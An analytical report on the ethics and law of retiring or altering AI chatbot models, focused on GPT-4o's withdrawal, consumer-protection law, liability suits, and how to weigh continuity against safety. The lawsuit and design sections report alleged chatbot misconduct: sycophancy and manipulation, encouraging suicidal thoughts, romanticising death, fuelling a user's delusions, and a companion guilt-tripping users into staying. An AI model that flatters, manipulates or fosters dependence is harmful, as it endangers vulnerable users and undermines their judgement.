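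Providers have a duty to give notice of changes because users rely on their models, and OpenAI has also promised to do so. A danger to life overrides this duty, as it overrides most promises, but a provider that breaks its word for a good reason still has to make amends, just as someone who misses a friend's wedding to help at a road accident should at least call.

A provider that invites users to rely on a model also has a duty to help them move to a substitute, and its profit from that reliance is a reason for it to pay for the help. A business might need a way to check the substitute's work, and someone who loses an AI companion may need somebody to talk to.

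The case for letting users keep a model is strongest for subscribers who picked GPT-4o by name and paid for it. It weakens when the harm falls on other people or the model has badly impaired the user's judgement. #Keep4o Community proposes a "Legacy Tier", in which people would pay extra for a version of GPT-4o that never changed, up to a daily limit. The fee would help cover the cost but wouldn't reduce the harm. The suggested basic limit of 50,000 tokens a day, roughly 37,000 English words, would hardly restrain the heavy use that goes with dependence. Freezing the model, which campaigners present as an advantage, would also prevent OpenAI from correcting any fault it found later.

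A duty to preserve a model can mean just storing it, which is much less demanding than keeping it running. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The best argument for storing old models is that a provider may be wrong about how dangerous one is. Researchers could later test the old version, and the company could bring it back if it was less dangerous than first thought.

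A provider could have a duty never to change a model only if it had explicitly promised not to, and even that promise could not oblige it to keep endangering people who had no part in the agreement. Developers who pay to use a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, already get a temporary form of this duty. If a chatbot can be part of its user's mind, the provider needs a stronger reason to change it, but a serious danger would still be reason enough.

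### European law gives users a way out

The most directly relevant law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), on contracts for digital content and services. Member states have applied it through their own laws since January 2022. It covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money, so people who use a chatbot for free may have rights too.

Article 19 concerns services that a company (the "trader") supplies over a period of time. The trader may change such a service beyond what is needed to keep it up to the required standard, but only on these conditions:

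- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The trader informs the consumer of the change clearly.
- If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the trader also gives reasonable advance notice on a durable medium, such as an email. The notice must describe the change and its timing, and explain the consumer's right to leave or to keep the unmodified version.

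Consumers can end the contract free of charge if a change affects them in more than a minor way. They have 30 days from the change or from being told about it, whichever is later. Suppose a woman pays €20 a month for a chatbot and the provider removes her preferred model halfway through the month. If that counts as more than minor, she can leave and recover about €10 for the unused half. The directive and data protection law also let her take much of what she wrote or uploaded. The right to leave is worth more to someone who has paid for a year, since a monthly subscriber could have cancelled anyway.

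The directive's preamble requires the size of the effect to be judged objectively, by what is normal for services of the same type. The effect would probably be large enough if a planner could no longer handle dates, but it might not be if a companion became more formal and still answered as well as other chatbots. The person who lost Rui might therefore have no special right even to leave.

Consumers also lose the right to leave if the trader lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard. OpenAI did something like this for its subscribers when it brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, but free users would have had to start paying. The exception is less useful to a company removing a dangerous trait than to one making a change for convenience, because the old version may be too unsafe to meet the standard.

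A provider could argue that a safety update falls outside Article 19. Traders must supply the updates that keep a service up to standard, and a chatbot that encourages delusions arguably falls below that standard. On this reading, the provider would have to tell users about the update, but the update would not entitle them to end the contract. No court seems to have decided the point.

Users could point to Article 8, which lists "continuity" among the qualities consumers may reasonably expect and makes a company's public statements relevant to those expectations. They could cite what Altman said about keeping GPT-4o. But "continuity" here probably means uninterrupted service, which a provider can maintain while changing the model.

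Under Article 22 of the directive, a contract term does not bind consumers if it removes these protections before the trader has told them of the change. A trader that meets the conditions need not keep the old version, so the directive protects consumers' ability to leave rather than their access to that version. That may be adequate for someone who wants a refund and a different tool, but someone who wanted GPT-4o itself could not get it from another company.

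### Laws that push providers to change

Other laws make it risky to leave a harmful model alone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A manufacturer that was not careless must still compensate people injured by its defective product, and injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.

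Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that a product was probably not defective when they released it, but not if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within their control. A chatbot provider runs the model on computers it controls, so it could seldom argue that it was unable to issue an update. The directive increases a provider's exposure to damages if it omits safety updates, though it does not oblige anyone to issue them.

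OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT before these rules began to apply, so the rules matter mainly for its successors. Providers could also argue that the rules don't cover a chatbot's advice, because the preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product.

An update can itself be a defect. A man who became clinically depressed after an update made his AI companion cold might sue. But he would have to show that the new version was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which would be difficult if the provider had made the change to stop the model encouraging suicide. The directive therefore exposes a provider to much more risk for leaving a dangerous trait in place than for removing one that people loved.

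California and New York regulate companion chatbots directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering one without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law defines companion chatbots to include systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which may cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

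New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators must remind users of every age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Both states require safeguards around a model, which OpenAI could probably have provided while keeping GPT-4o, though some users may dislike a companion that keeps reminding them it is a machine. Neither law requires an operator to warn users before changing a companion or to explain the change. Luka's overnight change to every Replika in 2023 would not have broken either law.

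### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Families and users in the United States have sued OpenAI for failing to protect people from its models. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It argued in court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

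Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2025. The Associated Press reported that they concerned six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative.

A San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The newer suits allege a wider range of harms. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Paul Hebert, founder of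 the AI Recovery Collective, is suing over psychological harm to himself in 2025 and says that OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide (Tech Observer).

The Focal takes its headline from the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death after he began to express suicidal thoughts in late March. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so a newer model almost certainly wrote those replies. If the allegations are true, withdrawing GPT-4o did not remove the danger that critics associated with it.

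These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. The decisions so far have mostly been procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, reasoning that the related state cases would not settle every claim (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the San Francisco cases, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

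One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A plaintiff who proves that a product was defective doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless, but this rule does not generally apply to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and American courts have usually seen software that way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. But in 2025, according to the National Law Review, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's claims over her son's death treated Character.AI's companion chatbot as a product for the claims that concerned its design. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's replies were protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was at fault.

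The suits also give OpenAI a reason to withhold the explanation it owes users, and California law strengthens that reason. Many American courts do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of an earlier fault, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. But California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule does not cover strict liability claims, which require no proof of carelessness.

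### The states' suits

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, attribute long identical passages in the complaints to the states' shared lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

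OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to the Associated Press report *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026). The report notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the August 2026 teen version, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* stresses that these are claims for the courts to consider, not findings. The eight suits were less than two months old at the start of December, and no court appears to have ruled on their substance. Florida had sued in June, and in September a federal judge sent its case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Texas also sued in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

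The states' suits could give OpenAI a reason to be more open because they rely on consumer protection law, and a company that warns users about a model's flattery is harder to accuse of deceiving them. But the cases could also end in a settlement that changes ChatGPT. Fortune reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement. If OpenAI made a similar agreement, users who liked the model as it was would probably have no say in it.

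### Complaints about losing a model

There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit over the loss of a model, or of a regulator's decision on such a complaint. Users may have brought claims that aren't public, because OpenAI's consumer terms have sent most disputes with Americans to private arbitration. Lawyers might also turn such cases down, since a subscriber may have lost only a few dollars and companies generally reserve the right to change their services.

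Campaigners have tried to interest public authorities. #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) explains in German, English and French how to complain under Directive 2019/770 and includes an email template in each language. It appeared in March, which was late for many people. Europeans who had received proper notice had 30 days to leave after GPT-4o's retirement on 13 February, and that period ended on 15 March. They may have had a better complaint about the notice itself. According to the case file, OpenAI posted the announcement on its website and did not write to users directly. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about an earlier consumer law, that sending someone a link to an ordinary web page did not count as giving them information on a durable medium. If the campaigners are right, and if the loss of GPT-4o was more than minor, OpenAI may have broken the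 rule on advance notice, but the usual remedy would not include the model's return.

Campaigners for GPT-4o surveyed 645 people and prepared the findings for the justice departments of California and Delaware, whose attorneys general had reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. According to #Keep4o Community, 65% of respondents with disabilities used GPT-4o as a significant or essential accessibility aid, and 47% of current users had lost support at a critical moment because of routing. These figures may describe real hardship, but campaigners ran the survey, and every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs, which suggests that satisfied users did not take part. The case file also compares the model's effect on mental health to that of antidepressants, but a survey without a comparison group cannot support this in the way a randomised drug trial can.

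The campaigners argue that removal and routing had a "disparate impact" on disabled people under the Americans with Disabilities Act. This argument is more promising than one for a refund, because it concerns what people can no longer do. But regulations under the act do not generally require a business to stock special goods for disabled customers, and GPT-4o was not designed as an accessibility aid. The federal appeals court that covers California has also limited the relevant part of the act to businesses connected with a physical place, and ChatGPT has no such connection. A complaint might do better if it asked OpenAI to adapt its current models to disabled users' needs.

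The case file asked OpenAI for a written reply within three weeks. According to the file, the campaign's earlier appeals had gone unanswered. Neither state justice department appears to have acted on the survey.

At least one American court has put another person's safety ahead of a user's access to ChatGPT. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend said that he had used the chatbot to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. The order was temporary and rested on allegations.

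## How to weigh continuity against safety

Whether a provider should replace a harmful model this week or in three months, or make a narrower change instead, depends on how much harm the model does, how much harm the change would do, and who would suffer each. Laws and promises may oblige the provider to explain a change or announce it in advance, but they do not determine its timing or scope.

### What to weigh

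A provider needs to know how bad the harm is and how often it happens. Flattery that makes millions of people slightly too sure of themselves in a quarrel is a common but mild harm, so the provider can take months to train it out carefully. Encouraging a person's suicidal thoughts is much rarer but may be fatal. The worse the possible harm, the less proof a provider should wait for, because getting more proof often means letting more people be harmed.

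Even when a harm is grave, the urgency of a safety change depends on how much harm each week of delay would add. A provider can sometimes protect the people in most danger while it prepares a larger change. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, its router had been sending some sensitive messages to other models for four months. A longer notice period would have added little harm if the router was working. If it was missing many people in danger, OpenAI had a good reason to hurry, but it did not give users that reason.

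It also matters who would suffer. An adult who knows that a chatbot flatters people may accept the risk to himself, but he can't accept it for a child, or for a former girlfriend he is harassing with the chatbot's help. A change also hurts some users more than others, and sometimes they are the same people the chatbot is harming. Many of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied were afraid of losing the chatbot that was harming them.

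If a provider can remove only the harmful trait, it usually should, because users then keep everything else. OpenAI came close to this in April 2025, when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, removing the new flattery and returning users to the version they knew. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, faced a harder case with teenagers that October. According to K-12 Dive, the company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the danger lies in the relationship rather than in particular replies, filtering the replies won't remove it.

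A company can restore a retired model if it has kept a copy, whereas a death is permanent. This favours acting on incomplete evidence and correcting any mistake later, provided that the company would correct it. Users' losses are only partly reversible, however, because somebody who got GPT-4o back after a year would still have spent that year without it.

The provider has the most control over how abrupt the change is, meaning how much warning people get and how much changes at once. But giving warning delays the change, and the old model goes on doing harm in the meantime.

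### A million users and 12 weeks' notice

In an example with invented numbers, a provider has 1,000,000 users on an old model, 5,000 of whom are at high risk. Moving everyone to a newer model would prevent 2.5 serious harms a week, such as suicide attempts, all of them among the 5,000.

If the provider switches everyone today, it prevents all of these harms. If it gives 12 weeks' notice, 30 people come to serious harm in the meantime (12 weeks × 2.5 people per week).

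The provider could also try to identify the people at risk and move only them straight away. Suppose its detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The provider would then correctly move 4,000 people, but it would also move 49,750 of the 995,000 people who were not at risk. About 93% of the people it moved would not have needed moving, because there are 199 people who are not at risk for each person who is.

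If the harms fall evenly on the 5,000, moving 4,000 of them prevents 2 of the 2.5 harms a week and leaves 0.5, or 6 over the 12 weeks:

| What the provider does | Serious harms in 12 weeks | People who lose the old model at once |
|---|---|---|
| Switches everyone today | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Switches everyone after 12 weeks | 30 | 0 |
| Moves flagged users today and the rest after 12 weeks | 6 | 53,750 |

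Moving only flagged users prevents 24 harms and wrongly moves about 2,070 people for each harm prevented. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of users who aren't at risk instead of 5%, the provider would wrongly move 9,950 people, but they would still make up 71% of everyone it moved. That share may be higher in practice, because OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, well below the 0.5% assumed here.

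A provider should therefore assume that a flagged user is probably fine, and should not write to them as if they were ill. Switching single messages to another model, as OpenAI's router did, disrupts a wrongly flagged user less than moving them to it entirely, but people may still resent it. #Keep4o Community reports that in the campaigners' survey, 97% of former GPT-4o users gave routing as a reason for leaving, and only 3% of respondents said it had led them to reach out to other people. However, the campaign's supporters were probably the users who disliked routing most.

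### Many small losses against a few deaths

In the example, switching everyone today would prevent six more harms than moving only flagged users. It would also take the model away 12 weeks early from another 946,250 people, or about 158,000 for each harm prevented. Philosophers disagree about whether enough small losses can ever justify letting one person suffer grave harm.

Scanlon thinks small losses to many people cannot add up to outweigh a serious harm to one person. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and no one experiences the viewers' combined disappointment.

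Alastair Norcross defended the opposite view in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet few people think a government must impose one. They seem to accept that the convenience of millions of drivers can outweigh some deaths.

The chatbot example is more like the case of Jones and the viewers than the speed limit. Most drivers share both the convenience and the danger, but in the chatbot example the 5,000 people at high risk each face a 1 in 2,000 chance of serious harm every week, and the other 995,000 face none. Unlike Jones, many of the people in danger want the model to stay. How much their preference counts depends on whether the model or an illness has impaired their judgement.

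Alex Voorhoeve takes a position between these two in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He thinks no number of small losses can outweigh a death, but enough serious ones can. His test is whether a person could reasonably refuse to bear the loss to save a stranger's life. Nobody could reasonably refuse to put up with a stiffer chatbot for 12 weeks to save a life, so even a million such losses count for nothing against one death. A person could perhaps reasonably refuse to lose their livelihood or fall into a long depression, so enough of those losses could outweigh a death.

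Critics find this line hard to defend because a loss just below it would count for nothing even if a billion people suffered it, while a few thousand losses just above it might outweigh a death. But Voorhoeve's view fits most people's judgements about these cases better than either extreme. On his view, a provider needs to find out how many of its users would lose something grave, not just how many would be annoyed. OpenAI's 0.1% figure for GPT-4o's daily use did not measure grave losses.

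### If the switch itself does harm

The example has assumed so far that an abrupt switch seriously harms nobody. Suppose instead that it seriously harms 1% of the people at high risk, and that 12 weeks' notice would prevent this. Switching everyone today would then harm 50 people. Waiting would still harm 30, so the slow switch would now be safer.

An abrupt move and a delay each lead to 30 harms at 0.6%. If the provider is counting only serious harms, it should move quickly below that figure and wait above it. Moving flagged users first never gives the lowest count, because it moves 80% of the people at risk abruptly and leaves the other 20% with the old model. At 1% it leads to 46 harms, 40 from the abrupt move and 6 from the delay. Its advantage is that it spares most other users the abrupt move.

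Advance notice probably does not prevent all the harm of losing a chatbot, since people who knew that the Soulmate app was closing still grieved. If notice prevented only half of that harm, the provider should make the change quickly unless an abrupt switch harmed more than 1.2% of the people at risk.

Nobody has measured this percentage for any chatbot. A small difference in it reverses the answer, so a provider needs to know more than how dangerous its old model is to choose a date. Medicine has more experience withdrawing something that harms some people and helps others.

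### Lotronex: withdrawn, then restricted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew it that November. By then, according to FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*, there had been at least 49 cases of ischaemic colitis (bowel damage from poor blood flow) and 21 of serious complications of constipation. Some patients had died.

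Patients wrote to the FDA asking for the drug back. Janet Woodcock, who ran its centre for drugs, replied in December. In *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000), she acknowledged that many users had not had these side effects and that the illness could be debilitating. She explained that the FDA had offered the company a restricted programme, in which patients badly affected by the illness could keep taking the drug under close monitoring. The company had chosen to withdraw it instead.

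Thousands of patients protested after Lotronex left the market, and some said no other treatment had helped them, according to California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market*. PFMD's *How patients' voices can change drug approval* describes one campaign, the Lotronex Action Group, which argued that some patients would accept more risk than regulators expected.

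In June 2002, 19 months after its withdrawal, the drug became the first withdrawn over safety that the FDA allowed back. The FDA limited it to women with severe symptoms whom conventional treatment had not helped (FDA, 2002). Fewer than 5% of cases of the illness count as severe. Doctors had to enrol before prescribing it and agree to report serious side effects. By March 2002 the FDA had received reports of 84 cases of ischaemic colitis and 113 of serious constipation, with two deaths in each group. The press reported seven deaths.

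The FDA's restrictions selected the patients with the most to gain, for whom the same risk was more worth taking. The agency had not found a way to identify the people at risk. Public Citizen's *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)* quotes a November 2000 memo in which FDA staff found "no known risk factors" that could predict either complication. A chatbot provider that is poor at detecting at-risk users could similarly keep an old model for people who show an unusual need for it, such as a disabled user whose work depends on it.

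The FDA also relaxed the restrictions as it learned more. It made training for doctors voluntary in 2016 and later ended the special programme, in 2023 according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*. Reports of the two complications had stayed stable since 2002. The drug still carries warnings, and the number of patients taking it has kept falling. Patients who needed the drug could return to it because the company could still make it, and the FDA could judge the restrictions because it had years of reports.

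### Opioids: the danger of stopping suddenly

Opioid painkillers can be dangerous both to keep taking and to stop. FDA (2019) announced that it had received reports of serious harm, including withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain, psychological distress and suicide, in physically dependent patients whose doctors had suddenly stopped their medicine or rapidly cut the dose. The agency required new prescribing information to guide doctors in reducing doses gradually, and American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Releases Statement on Opioid Analgesic Label Changes* quotes its advice to tailor each reduction to the patient.

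HealthDay's *Don't suddenly stop taking a prescribed opioid, FDA warns* (2019) reports another danger, that patients in withdrawal may look for opioids elsewhere. Chatbot users can find a substitute in minutes. If a fifth of the people at high risk in the example left for an equally harmful chatbot, an abrupt switch would prevent 2 harms a week instead of 2.5, and the provider could no longer protect those who had left.

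Reducing a dose gradually may not be safe either. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) studied more than 100,000 American patients on long-term, higher-dose opioids. There were 7.6 mental health crises per 100 patients per year after a dose reduction had begun, and 3.3 otherwise. Doctors may have cut the doses of patients who were already struggling, so this does not prove that the reductions caused the crises.

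The comparison with medicine breaks down in several places:

- Opioids cause physical dependence, and doctors know what withdrawal from them looks like. Research has not established an equivalent condition for chatbots, so the example's 1% might be far too high.
- A doctor can examine each patient and adjust the pace. A chatbot provider changes the model for thousands of people at once and knows them only through what they type.
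- Alosetron had been through trials for a defined illness, and a regulator independent of the company weighed the results. Nobody has comparable evidence of what GPT-4o did for people, and OpenAI decided its future alone.
- A smaller dose of an opioid is generally less dangerous. Less time with a chatbot probably means less dependence, but a suicidal person may need only one bad conversation.
- Tablets do not ask patients to stay. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, report a user's account of a character that acted upset at the news that the user would be away. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, though they knew the chatbot wasn't real.

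### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have created, has come closest to weaning people off a chatbot gradually. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and lower the limit over the following weeks. The company was facing questions from regulators and several lawsuits, at least one of them connected to a teenager's suicide.

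A falling limit on chat time is a sensible compromise between stopping at once and waiting. If harm in the earlier example were proportional to chat time, reducing everyone's time evenly to zero over 12 weeks would cut the harms from the delay from 30 to about 15. People would also have time to adjust.

Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that Character.AI also worked with ConnectSafely, a nonprofit, to consult teenagers about the announcement. The company gave users time to download their chats, apologised to them, and arranged for two outside services to help those at risk. It offered a replacement called Stories, in which users choose how a plot develops (TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*). Someone who used the service mainly for fiction might accept Stories, but it could hardly replace a confidant.

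Some supporters of the ban thought four weeks was too short. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that children might feel as if their best friend had died. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that she asked the state's public health department to alert parents. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses AI products for families, said the time limits were better than "cold turkey" but a slower reduction would be safer. He also wanted the company to connect distressed children to clinicians.

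Some teenagers grieved, and one wrote on Reddit about crying for days. Namvarpour and colleagues found that some people accepted limits for minors and a ban on sexual material, but called it harmful to remove emotional and creative uses all at once. They wanted time to adjust and an alternative to move to. The study covers 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as likely to be from teenagers, without confirming anyone's age, so it shows what some users objected to but not how many were harmed.

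It is also unclear how many teenagers left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 2026 study of young people's use of the service, notes that weak enforcement let them sign up with a false age. A child who did so would get the adult version without the protections for teenagers. Stricter checks can also drive users away. One person in Namvarpour's study left a platform after it asked them to verify their face.

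The ban still fits the factors better than the retirement of GPT-4o did. It protected children, removed the feature the company blamed, and came in steps with support. But nobody appears to have published figures on whether self-harm or distress rose or fell afterwards, so other companies cannot tell whether four weeks was too long or too short.

### Remedies that leave the provider in control

Notice helps most when it makes clear what is ending. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts on lost or altered AI companions. People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion, and one described being addicted to the cycle. People who saw the loss as final, or who ended the relationship themselves, seemed better able to move on. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a table in the paper lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response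 in every pattern of loss, including endings that users chose. People who chose to leave may also have already been readier to move on.

This is consistent with De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, in which an option to go back reduced expected mourning, because a real option differs from a vague hope. A company that intends to restore a model should give the date, and one that does not should say so plainly instead of leaving users to search for a setting that brings it back.

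Poonsiriwong and colleagues also suggest assessing the emotional effects of a change before making it, running the old and new models side by side for a while, and adding a "sunset mode" in which the companion acknowledges that it will soon change. Nobody has tested these designs. A flattering model might handle the farewell badly, for instance by telling a dependent user how much the change will make it suffer.

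Warmth settings could restore some of what users miss without bringing back the flattery. One user in Namvarpour's study recognised a companion by its wording, emojis and excited punctuation, which a provider could safely restore. But because warmth and sycophancy can increase together during training, a provider should test the warmest setting for flattery before offering it.

A provider can also keep an old model available to some users, as OpenAI did for organisations. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* tells administrators how to turn on older models for "a limited transition period" while staff finish projects and update their tools. The page lists GPT-4o as both retired and available, so it is unclear whether organisations kept it past the April date OpenAI had announced. Individual subscribers with half-finished projects had the same need and got 15 days.

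Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but let paying customers keep using it, 量子位 reported. This suggests that keeping an old model for a small group can be affordable, though harm to people was not the reason Anthropic retired Opus 3.

For a model that does harm, the rules for alosetron are a better guide than the Keep4o campaign's proposed Legacy Tier, which would limit how much people used GPT-4o but not who could use it. A provider could admit adults with a specific need, tell them plainly about the model's faults, and keep sending dangerous conversations to a safer model. It could review the results after a few months and expand or end the scheme. Many campaigners would probably refuse these terms, because they object to routing and want a model that never changes.

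Any such scheme requires the provider to keep the old model's weights, but storing them costs little compared with running the model.

### Publishing the weights

Some campaigners no longer want to depend on OpenAI's decision. On 7 October 2026 a Keep4o supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that the company publish the weights of models it has retired, starting with GPT-4o. OpenAI could keep its training data, methods and internal tools private. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a cooked dish without the recipe, and pointed out that OpenAI would not have to pay to run the model. BlueBeba also accused the company of calling GPT-4o too outdated to keep while treating it as too valuable to release.

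Earlier proposals differed mainly over the licence. *Save GPT-4o*, the petition of February 2026, asked for the model to be released for non-commercial research and had 472 signatures by October. In July, the coalition demanded the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, which also allows commercial use. It argued that OpenAI's own August 2024 safety report had rated GPT-4o as low risk in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But the same report rated it medium risk for persuasion, the category closest to the harms in dispute.

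There are good arguments for publication. Users would no longer lose a companion because a company changed its plans, and researchers could test claims about GPT-4o that only OpenAI can test now. OpenAI has published models before, including GPT-2, according to its *Open weights and AI for all*. It has also kept selling versions of GPT-4o to developers, which makes it harder to claim that the model is too dangerous for anyone to have. People who want a flattering chatbot can already find one.

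If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, it could not recall or correct the copies. At present it can cut off a developer who misuses the model through its service, or close the service. The copies would also come without OpenAI's router, age checks and safety summaries. *Open Source GPT-4o*, another petition, calls for users to be able to "preserve & patch locally", but a person who can patch a model can also remove its refusals. Few people own computers powerful enough to run a model of GPT-4o's likely size, so most would use it through companies that host it, and those companies might have strong reasons to encourage attachment.

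The people most attached to GPT-4o would be the most likely to seek out a copy. In the invented example, if a tenth of the high-risk users moved to a copy and their risk stayed the same, they would suffer 13 serious harms a year, and the provider could do nothing to prevent those harms. A company that keeps the weights can bring back a model it retired by mistake, but it can't undo publishing them.

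OpenAI could commit publicly to keeping GPT-4o in storage and let outside researchers study it on OpenAI's computers. The researchers could then test independently whether the model was as harmful as its critics believe. Users would not get their companions back unless OpenAI decided to restore the model because of the results.
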